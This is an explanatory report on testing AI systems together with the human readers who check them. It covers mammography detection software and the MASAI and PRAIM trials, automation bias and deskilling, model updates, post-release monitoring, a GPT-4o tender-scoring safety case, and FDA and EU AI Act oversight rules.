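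Comparing readers with and without the AI on the same cases avoids part of this problem, because prevalence is equally high in both conditions. But the AI may affect readers differently when disease is rare. Radiologists who expect half the mammograms in a study to show cancer may search each whole image regardless of what the AI marks. At work, where nearly every mammogram is normal, they may only glance at those the AI hasn't marked. The study would then underestimate how often the AI's failure to mark a cancer leads radiologists to miss it in daily practice.

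An unusually high number of AI errors can bias a study in two directions. Readers may grow warier of the AI than they would be at work, but the extra errors make the AI's average benefit look smaller than it is.

FDA also warns that readers may behave differently when they know that their answers won't affect anyone's care. The direction of the change is hard to predict. A radiologist may concentrate less when a mistake can't harm a patient. But recalling a healthy woman also does no harm in a study, so radiologists may recall more women and find more cancers than they would at work.

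Study readers without a time limit will usually catch more errors than a physician with forty messages waiting. The effect of using volunteers is harder to predict, because people who sign up for a study of AI may be enthusiasts who follow the AI's advice too readily or specialists who hardly need it. A hospital can at least check whether the study readers' experience matches that of its own staff.

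### The laboratory effect

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues tested how well laboratory readings represent clinical ones. Nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in the laboratory that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Both sets of mammograms contained more abnormal cases than usual. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their clinical results varied less from person to person.

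The radiologists did better in the clinic than in the study, contrary to the common worry that studies overstate how well readers perform. They may have taken more care when patients depended on them. They may also have had more information. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) note in *Screening Mammography* that in some earlier comparisons, radiologists had detection software or additional images only in the clinic.

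To try to remove such differences, Soh and colleagues asked ten expert readers in Australia to reread 200 mammograms each in a laboratory, and compared the results with the same readers' original reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers could see the women's previous mammograms, as they could at work, and 0.69 when they couldn't. For five other readers who did the same laboratory test twice, it was 0.77. Laboratory readings therefore agreed with clinical readings almost as closely as with other laboratory readings.

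The readers seemed to find more cancers in the tests than they had in the clinic, but the choice of cases could explain this. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, so clinical sensitivity was about 50% by design. If the reader has an 80% chance of spotting each of these cancers on any given day, a second reading will find about 16 of the 20 without any change in the reader's skill. A set of only cancers the reader had found would have the opposite bias, because a second reading couldn't find more and would probably find fewer.

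Evans's radiologists found more cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, Gur's did better in the clinic, and Soh's did about equally well in both. Because the difference varies from study to study, an evaluator can't correct for it by taking a few points off every laboratory result, and can only know how readers perform in the clinic by measuring it there.

### Detection software in American mammography

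Mammography provides the longest test of whether study results hold in daily practice. The FDA approved the first detection software for mammograms in 1998. The early studies that supported it mainly measured how many cancers the software marked on selected images. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for the software's use. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 they used it for 74% of those in the Medicare population.

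*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists on 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after a negative screening. With CAD software, 17 of the radiologists found more of these cancers, but all 19 recalled more patients.

The first large study of ordinary practice was less encouraging. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reports that Joshua Fenton's team examined screening at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. The team linked the mammograms of more than 222,000 women to cancer registries, which let it count the cancers radiologists had missed. Seven facilities began using the software during those years. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from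 4.15 to 4.20.

Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be chance because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. The area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. If the software had only made radiologists more likely to recall women, the area would have stayed the same, so the lower figure suggests that they also became worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. However, this comparison included facilities that never used the software, and differences between the facilities could explain part of the gap.

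The radiologists may still have been learning to use the software. Leaving out the first three months at each facility didn't improve the results, but three months may be too short. A later analysis found much less harm. According to NEJM Clinician, it covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres from 1998 to 2006, and found that specificity at the centres that adopted the software fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, while sensitivity didn't change.

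By then, clinics were replacing film with digital mammograms. The next comparison came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which pools data from American mammography registries. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with detection software and 129,807 without it.

| | Cancers found without software | Cancers found with software | False alarms without software | False alarms with software |
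|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 19 radiologists | 32.2% | 42.1% | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| Seven facilities before and after adoption | 80.4% | 84.0% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Digital mammograms, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 8.6% | 8.4% |

The digital results show no benefit from the software, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with it did not change this. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. This comparison removes differences between radiologists, but not between clinics or patients. Radiologists may also have used the software more often on difficult mammograms. These 107 read only about 46,000 mammograms without it, which would include roughly 230 cancers, so the drop in sensitivity is much less certain than the lack of benefit.

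One likely reason the gains didn't carry over is the number of false marks. Radiologists who dismiss false marks all day may well dismiss a mark that points to a cancer. In the test with 19 radiologists, roughly one mark in twenty pointed to a cancer. In ordinary screening, even if the software raised sensitivity by a fifth, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found.

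Radiologists may also have overlooked cancers that the software didn't mark, as the readers tested by Taib and colleagues did with a newer AI. Those misses would offset some of the benefit of the correct marks. Or radiologists may have looked at the marks before finishing their own search, although the software was meant to be used afterward. The registry data can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because the registries didn't record what a radiologist thought before seeing the marks.

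A British trial had a better result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader who used detection software with two readers who didn't, among 31,057 women. One reader with the software found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers found 87.7%, though recalls were slightly more common with the software (3.9% compared with 3.4%). The trial doesn't contradict the American results, because it had no group with a single unaided reader and so can't show how much the software contributed. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* and judged the evidence insufficient to answer that question.

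### Newer AI in Swedish screening

Current systems are much more accurate than the software of the 2000s, and some of the evidence for them comes from working screening programmes. The largest randomised trial is MASAI. It assigned 105,915 Swedish women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

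In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

Sánchez describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could just about be due to chance. In the full trial, they found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a clear difference. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also reports that the AI reduced the reading workload by 44% without a significant rise in false positives.

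Researchers count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists still missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancer results for MASAI. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

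Those rates amount to about 82 and 93 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 1.18. An increase in interval cancers of more than about 18% is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't establish that they became rarer. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

Every additional cancer found raises sensitivity, whether or not the woman benefits, so the gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. The European panel points out that most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding them earlier may still save lives, though some might never have caused harm.

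MASAI tested the whole pipeline, including the cut from two readers to one for most mammograms. A screening programme needs that result if it wants to copy the arrangement. But the trial's totals don't show how radiologists respond to AI errors. The AI may have given some of the 82 interval cancers a low score, and the only radiologist may have agreed. It may have marked others that the radiologists then dismissed. Some may have been invisible at the time. Sorting the interval cancers by the AI's scores and marks would help, but it wouldn't show what the same radiologist would have decided without the AI.

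The size of the benefit also depends on how a programme uses the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, considers MASAI alongside two other prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised the number of cancers found by 4% (confidence interval 0% to 9%). In the Korean study AI-STREAM, where a single radiologist read each mammogram, AI raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The reviewers calculated a combined average but advise against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

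### What a German study recorded

The German PRAIM study covered more women than MASAI but didn't assign them at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women, 260,739 of them with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled a slightly smaller share of women when they used AI.

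Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI-supported viewer. If they preferred it for women who seemed more likely to have cancer, the AI would appear to find more cancers even if it had no effect. If they preferred it for easy, normal mammograms, its benefit would appear smaller than it was. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, including which radiologists had read the mammograms, but they couldn't adjust for anything nobody recorded, such as a radiologist's hunch.

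PRAIM provides some information about disagreements between radiologists and the AI. When a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists also found 20 cancers on mammograms that the AI had labelled normal.

The readers caught those 20 AI errors, but the miss rate *m* also depends on how many they let through. It would be 50% if they overlooked cancer in 20 other women labelled "normal", and 90% if they overlooked it in 180. Only follow-up can show how many cancers they overlooked, and some of the cancers found later will be new ones that no reader could have seen.

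### Readers who get used to the AI

People may check automation less carefully once it has proved dependable, which researchers call *complacency*. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automated system meant to handle engine faults. Participants caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the automation also caught most of its failures.

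The participants were not clinicians and used the system for only a few hours, so the figures don't carry over to a hospital. But the experiment suggests that a consistent AI and a busy reader are a bad combination. Most hospitals would want a consistent AI, and their readers are busy.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on an AI and how much they have good reason to. They argue that this gap can grow with every satisfactory use, because serious failures are too rare to correct it. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data. Growing reliance is partly reasonable, since a physician who has seen a thousand good drafts has learned something about the AI. A hospital could find out whether checking has deteriorated by repeating the same kind of test with planted errors after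 one month, six months and a year, using new errors each time.

Readers may also lose some of the skill they need for checking, which is called *deskilling*. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

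The study was observational, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less actively because they were used to the AI pointing out polyps. Lost skill and less active searching would be equally bad for a patient examined when the AI isn't available.

Deskilling would also distort later reader studies. If doctors who have used an AI for years become worse at reading without it, the difference between aided and unaided reading grows even if aided reading hasn't improved. The AI would then look more useful than it was when the hospital bought it. The hospital could detect this by comparing the results with unaided readings from before the AI arrived, if it recorded them.

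### Heavier workloads

A hospital may use the time that AI saves to give each reader more cases. In the MASAI trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, from two per mammogram to about 1.1. If a programme cut its radiologists' hours by the same 44%, each would do as many readings per hour as before. If it cut their hours by half, each would have to do about 12% more per hour, and the trial's results might no longer apply.

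Even at the same pace, readers would see a larger share of suspicious mammograms, because many of the second readings that disappear are of low-risk ones. This may keep readers alert or tire them. A hospital that plans to cut staff should therefore run its test under the planned workload, with the same number of cases per hour and the same interruptions.

### Updates that change the errors

Both the AI and its readers can change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on mammograms from Norwegian screening. The older version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%.

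Almost all of the improvement was therefore on cancers that radiologists had already found without AI. The table applies the Norwegian percentages to a hypothetical programme in which radiologists find 600 cancers and miss 200 that later appear as interval cancers.

| Cancers without the highest score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by radiologists | 77 | 39 |
| Missed by radiologists | 110 | 111 |
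| Share missed by radiologists | 59% | 74% |

The new version fails to give the highest score to 150 cancers, down from 187, but radiologists working without AI missed as many of those 150 as of the original 187. Their miss rate on the AI's errors therefore rises from 59% to 74%, although they haven't become any worse. The update may still help in an arrangement like MASAI's, because more cancers would get two readers. Some interval cancers leave no visible trace on the earlier mammogram, so no update could detect them there.

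An AI can start getting different cases wrong even when its total error rate changes little. Suppose an update lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.5% by fixing errors in 1.2% of all cases and introducing new ones in 0.7%. Nearly half of the new version's errors would then be in cases that the old version got right. A physician who had learned where the old version tended to fail might trust the new version in the cases where it now makes errors.

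### Reverted code as a measure of errors

When a developer at a software company proposes a change to a program, in what is called a pull request, a colleague usually reviews it before it takes effect. If the change later causes trouble, the company can *revert*, or undo, it. The share of changes that developers revert might therefore show how many errors got past review, without the need for a special study.

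*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted didn't rise. This is some evidence against a flood of changes that obviously broke the company's software, but much weaker evidence that reviewers caught as many errors as before.

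Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. It is often easier to fix the problem with another change, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious error that gets past review, and developers revert a quarter of those, or 1% of all changes. If the rate of escaped errors doubles to 8%, but developers have so much new code to watch that they revert only one in eight of them, the revert rate is still 1%.

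If output doubles and the error rate stays the same, there will be twice as many errors, unless each change is half as large. To find out how many errors reviewers miss, the company could randomly sample accepted changes from before and after the doubling and have experienced developers review them again, without telling them which period each change came from. It could also count later fixes and security problems and trace each one to the change that caused it.

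### Monitoring after release

A hospital can use the same approach by drawing a random sample of finished cases and having a second reader judge each one without seeing the AI output or the first reader's decision. The sample has to include cases in which the first reader agreed with the AI, because those cases contain the undetected AI errors. FDA uses the term *verification bias* for the distortion that arises when an analysis includes only cases with a confirmed right answer. A hospital would introduce this bias if it rechecked only recalled patients or cases in which the reader overruled the AI.

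If 1% of final results are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate will run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a severe rise in errors but too small to detect a gradual one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the hospital needs about 2,300 cases from each period. It can save some work by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as cases in which the AI's confidence was low, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

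Independent rereading still underestimates the error rate if the second reader overlooks the same things as the first. Two radiologists often miss the same cancers, as the counts from Sossavi and colleagues showed, so a hospital also needs to measure outcomes that don't depend on another reader.

Tracking override rates takes much less work than rereading cases, because software can record every time a reader rejects the AI output, but the same change in the rate can mean that results have improved or worsened. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and readers overrule it in half of those and never when it is right. They override 1% of outputs, and 1% of final results are wrong. A year later, the override rate has fallen to 0.5%. If the AI now makes half as many errors and readers catch the same share, 0.5% of final results are wrong. If the AI hasn't changed but readers now catch only a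 quarter of its errors, 1.5% are wrong. The override rate can't show which of these has happened, but a change in it is a good reason to reread more cases.

Later outcomes, such as interval cancers, are more convincing but take longer to measure. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Interval cancers are also rare. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would have about 155 at MASAI's rate, and that number could easily vary by 24 in either direction by chance, so a 10% rise in one year would be indistinguishable from chance.

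The numbers are far smaller for individual radiologists. Soh and colleagues mention that about seven women in 1,000 have cancer at screening and that audits can take years to show whether a reader meets national standards. A radiologist who reads 6,000 mammograms a year, the median in their study, would see about 42 cancers. The hospital may have installed another version of the AI before an audit includes enough cancers to judge that radiologist.

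An update therefore calls for a new test before readers start using it. The hospital or the maker can run the old and new versions on the same recent cases with known answers and list those that only the new version gets wrong. Readers can then judge a sample of these cases, mixed with ordinary ones. This would show whether readers can catch the errors that the update introduced. The AI's overall accuracy would still need a separate test, for which FDA encourages makers to collect new cases whenever they retrain the algorithm.

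If the new errors are no more frequent than the old ones and readers catch them at least as often, the hospital has some reason to keep relying on its earlier results. If readers miss most of the new errors, the hospital can delay the update, or install it and have a second person read the kinds of cases in which the new version fails.

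## Whether testing the whole pipeline supports a safety claim

In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers set out a *safety case*: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose and setting. A hospital that has tested its physicians and its AI together could do the same. Its main evidence would be a low residual error rate, the share of results still wrong after the physicians have finished. To get from there to "this pipeline is safe enough to use", the hospital needs five premises:

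1. Patients come to harm only through final results.
2. The readers in the test resemble the readers who will do the work.
3. The AI errors in the test resemble the errors the AI will make.
4. Readers are able to reject a wrong output, and free to do so.
5. All of this will stay true for as long as the hospital relies on the test.

If one of them is false, the hospital can have an excellent test result and still harm patients.

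### Weak points in the argument

An evaluator can ignore a wrong draft that a physician deletes, because it never reaches the patient. But checking only whether each final result is right can miss other harms. Correct advice to go to hospital may arrive two days late because the physician was busy repairing other drafts. Discrimination can also be invisible in any single result. Suppose an AI at a bank recommends rejecting 10 of 100 creditworthy men and 20 of 100 equally creditworthy women, and the loan officer agrees each time. The error rate for these applicants is 15%, which doesn't show that two thirds of the errors fall on women. The evaluator can still rely on final results by counting late answers as wrong and comparing error rates between groups. This makes the test more complicated, but it detects both kinds of harm.

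The premise about readers depends partly on whether results carry over to daily practice, which a hospital can investigate by testing its own staff. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that FDA is also considering whether software is riskier when used by generalists than by specialists, so a test with specialists may not apply to a family practice. A deeper objection is that each patient depends on one reader, who may miss far more errors than average. Suppose nine physicians each miss 12% of the AI's errors and a tenth misses 92%. The hospital's average is 20%, which greatly understates the risk for patients whose messages go to the tenth physician. The hospital can respond by reporting the spread as well as the average. Ten planted errors per physician are too few to rank colleagues of similar ability, but they would reveal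 a miss rate as high as the tenth physician's.

It is harder to show that the tested errors resemble the real ones, because researchers can't plant kinds of errors they haven't thought of. Language models add to this difficulty. They accept open-ended inputs and can respond differently to similar ones, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary of a paper FDA published in August. Their errors may also be worded more persuasively than the ones a researcher plants. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident wording increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

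An evaluator can still put a limit on the damage by assuming the worst about untested errors. Suppose readers miss 20% of the kinds of error in the test, and experts audit 60 of the AI's real errors and find that all of them are of those kinds. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that other kinds make up less than about 5% of the AI's errors. If readers miss every one of those, the overall miss rate is at most

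0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 100% = 24%

If an AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, the number that get past the reader rises from 40 to 48. This is reassuring about the number of missed errors but not their severity, since the eight extra errors could be the deadly ones. The auditors may also fail to recognise some errors.

Many researchers' main doubt is whether readers can reject a wrong output. After their experiment with a systematically biased AI, Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe. AuntMinnieEurope reports that an accompanying editorial, led by Rohan Khera of Yale, added that time pressure would probably compound the errors. Testing the whole pipeline addresses this doubt well because it measures readers' ability to reject wrong outputs instead of assuming it. A reader beyond the competence limit, who can't tell a right output from a wrong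 one, will miss the planted errors.

Readers may be less free to reject an output at work than in a study, where rejecting it has no consequences for them. At work, a rejection may mean a phone call, an extra form or an awkward conversation with a manager who bought the software to save time. A test captures these burdens only if it takes place in ordinary work, which is another reason to plant errors there.

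No test can establish the last premise, that its result will continue to hold. The hospital can instead state that its claim expires when the AI changes, when the workload exceeds the tested level, when a different group of readers takes over, or after a year. An evaluator can reasonably believe a claim with those limits. Without them, the hospital would be predicting software and working conditions that it may not control.

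### What a test of the AI alone can do

A standalone test takes much less time than a test of the whole pipeline. An AI can process 10,000 cases overnight. If 20 readers each judge 500 cases with and without the AI, their 20,000 readings take about 667 hours of clinicians' time at two minutes each. The hospital can also repeat the standalone test after every update without worrying that readers will tire or remember last month's cases.

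The standalone test also shows how much harm to expect if readers fail. Compare two pipelines whose readers never spoil a right output:

| | AI errors in 10,000 outputs | Share readers miss | Wrong final results | Wrong final results if readers stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, careful readers | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strong AI, careless readers | 125 | 80% | 100 | 125 |

A test of the whole pipeline gives both the same score. Most patients would be wise to prefer the second, because it would hardly get worse in a week when half the staff are ill. An evaluator needs the AI's own error rate to see the difference.

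However, that rate alone doesn't account for anything the reader does. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compares an AI for prostate biopsies with the unaided consensus of 11 pathologists. No pathologists in the study read biopsies with the AI's help, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't show how pathologists would use, modify or reject its output, or whether the AI would make them more accurate or faster.

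### The case for testing complete systems

Two editorials accompanied the July 2026 mammography study by Taib and colleagues. In one, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, argue that evaluation in medical imaging has to move from algorithms alone to complete diagnostic systems. They also want studies in diverse clinical environments to learn how people's use of the AI changes after deployment, according to AuntMinnie.

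The study itself strongly supports their view. Taib and colleagues found that, among cancers the AI had overlooked, readers missed about twice as many when they read with the AI as when they read without it. Separate tests of the AI and the readers could not have revealed this.

A complete system also includes the process for resolving disagreements. In European breast screening, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram, and a disagreement may go to arbitration. Sossavi and colleagues point out that if an AI replaces one of the radiologists, the amount of extra arbitration depends on how often the AI disagrees with the other, and that simulations based on old readings may underestimate this. If they do, arbitration could take up much of the time a programme saves on readings.

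Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna wrote the other editorial and drew a different practical lesson. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Clauser warns even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after an update. She recommends that each institution regularly evaluate its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. This is essentially a standalone test, and it fits well with what Abbasi and Giess propose. A hospital can test its AI every month and its readers once a year, and test the readers again whenever the monthly results change.

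The "clinical confirmation" in FDA's August 2026 discussion paper need not test the complete system. Mondaq lists several options for it, including evaluation on past patient data and "shadow deployment", in which the AI runs alongside ordinary care without influencing it. These two options would show how the AI handles real patients, but no reader acts on its output in either. For a device that depends on a clinician to catch its mistakes, they are still standalone tests, because they don't measure how often the clinician catches them.

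### Four hard cases

If a physician approves every draft without reading it, the residual error rate equals the AI's error rate, so testing the AI alone gives the right figure. A pipeline test also gives the right figure if the physician behaves the same way when observed, which is doubtful. If the AI's error rate is tolerable, patients are safe enough, but the claim that the physician's review makes them safe is false.

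If a physician ignores the draft and works out every reply from scratch, the error rate is the physician's own unaided rate, however good or bad the AI is. The standalone test is then irrelevant, and the pipeline test is accurate. But the hospital presumably bought the AI to save time, and this physician saves none. If readers in the test took six minutes per message and the hospital plans to allow two, the test measured a pipeline the hospital won't use. Evaluators should therefore report reading time next to every error rate and treat a safe but slow result as evidence about the slow pipeline only.

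The AI may also change without notice, because many products run on a model that another company maintains and can update at any time. An update makes the hospital's pipeline test out of date without the hospital knowing. The hospital could detect a changed model quickly by running a fixed set of cases with known answers through the AI every night, but this would not show whether readers will catch the new model's errors. It would also miss changes to how the outputs are presented. For example, if the maker redesigns the screen so that the physician sees the AI's conclusion before the patient's message, the physician's behaviour may change even though the outputs stay the same. Only a test with readers could detect that effect, so the maker has to announce such changes.

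In the last case, checking itself does harm. Suppose software finds blocked arteries on brain scans and could alert the stroke team directly, but the hospital has a radiologist confirm each alert first. Of 1,000 alerts, 20 are wrong. The radiologist catches 15 of those and confirms all 980 right ones, but delays each by 30 minutes. If the delay seriously harms more than 15 of those 980 patients, or about 1.5%, and a wrong alert does no more harm than one of those harmful delays, the hospital would do better without the check. A pipeline test that counted only errors would favour keeping the radiologist, and a test of the software alone would include neither the radiologist nor the delay. The evaluator has to record when each result arrives and know how delay affects patients, which neither test measures.

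### A safety case for judging tenders

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a pipeline outside medicine. When a government buys goods or services, two people traditionally score each supplier's bid independently and settle disagreements by discussion or through a third person. A pilot system replaced one of the two scorers with the language model GPT-4o, which received the bid, the policies and the scoring rules.

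Because no answer key exists for such scores, Lee and colleagues claim only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, not that the AI scores bids correctly. Their evidence comes from a test in which pairs of reviewers assessed 200 synthetic tenders. Two people's scores were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases on average, and a person's and the AI's in 2.8%. The 2.8% rate was also below a 5% threshold set in advance, so they conclude that the agency can safely adopt the system.

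The 5% threshold is a weaker test than it seems. Lee and colleagues define the added risk as the rate of inconsistency between a person and an AI minus the rate between two people, which is −0.2 percentage points, but they compare the first rate, 2.8%, with the threshold. If 5% is the limit for that rate, a person and an AI who were inconsistent in 4.9% of cases would pass, although two people are inconsistent in only about 3%. If 5% is the limit for the difference, even a rate of 7.9% would pass.

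The sample is also small. If 2.8% means about 6 of the 200 tenders, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%, which includes the threshold. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. That could be right if they counted several scores for each tender, but scores for the same tender aren't independent.

A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose reviewers only have to decide whether a bid meets a mandatory requirement:

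| | Each reviewer's error rate | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviewers | 1.5% | 0% | 3% |
| Poor reviewers with the same blind spots | 10% | 8.5% | 3% |

The reviewers in each pair disagree in 3% of cases. The good reviewers can find every error by discussing their disagreements, but the poor ones will let the wrong decision stand on 8.5% of bids, which they have no reason to discuss.

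A low rate of inconsistency could even be a warning that the reviewer is copying the AI. In the trial, the person and the AI scored the tenders independently, but the system is meant to help the remaining reviewer by providing its assessments and reasons. A reviewer who saw the AI's scores first and copied them would reduce the inconsistency to zero. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring agreement after adoption, but on that measure copying would look like success, when it should worry an evaluator.

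Agreement with past human decisions, another common measure, has the same weakness and also preserves old mistakes. The Australian passport officers described earlier judged only about half of their lists correctly. An AI that reproduced their decisions perfectly would be wrong on the other half, and a flawless AI would look unreliable because it would disagree with them that often. Lee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by not training the model on past scores, which they say would have inflated its agreement with people.

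The old process was never tested for correctness either, and an agency that must choose between the two needs some comparison. The trial gives some support to the modest claim that replacing one independent reviewer with GPT-4o leaves scores about as consistent as before, but it doesn't support the wider claim about safety and fairness. The agency could get closer to supporting the wider claim by planting known faults in bids, such as a missing certificate or a price that doesn't add up, and counting how many each pair of reviewers finds. It could also submit the same bid under different company names to see whether the scores change.

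### How regulators use the reader

American law can excuse software from testing because a person reads its output. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets this exemption. FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a new version on January 29.

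To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, which rules out mammography AI. It must work with medical information. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and point out what is missing or unusual for the particular patient.

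All of this helps a reader who wants to check, but it doesn't show that readers check well. FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. In experiments described earlier, physicians who could open the sources a language model cited still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. The exemption is therefore based on an assumption that readers can reject wrong outputs.

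Defenders of the exemption can reply that it marks the limits of one agency's authority and doesn't certify anything as safe. They can add that nobody makes publishers test whether physicians spot errors in textbooks, and that requiring reader studies for every program that looks up a guideline would keep useful tools away from patients. This argument is persuasive for a program that displays a guideline, but less so for one that names a diagnosis. FDA's examples of exempt programs include some that name a diagnosis, provided that the professional reviews the output and the program doesn't rely on images or similar data.

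FDA does recognise that review is unrealistic when software supports critical, time-sensitive decisions. It doesn't consider such software to meet the last condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation, and it says that automation bias increases under urgency. For example, software that predicts the risk of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours remains a device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary from the law firm Cooley, calls this reasoning controversial, since physicians make urgent decisions all the time and FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004. Newer experiments do support the concern, including the one in which people matching faces relied more on automation when they were short of time. But a heavy workload can also leave little time for review, and a physician with forty routine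 messages left to answer may have no more time for each than a colleague in an emergency room has for a decision.

FDA takes nearly the opposite approach in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. For software that counts as a device, FDA asks makers to consider how well the clinician and the software perform together, as a "human-AI team", and not just how well the model performs. The draft distinguishes the model, which is only the mathematical part, from the device as a whole. It also includes recommendations on usability and on monitoring performance after release. So a maker may have to measure how clinicians perform with software that reads an image, but not with exempt software that suggests a diagnosis from the written record.

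The draft is not binding, and FDA marked it as not for implementation. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who directs FDA's device centre, said the centre planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. One FDA planning list puts the draft on the B-list, below the most urgent topics. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

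Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable those people to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties closely match the premise that readers are able and free to reject an output. But Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer has to catch, so a maker could provide every required feature without knowing whether overseers notice mistakes.

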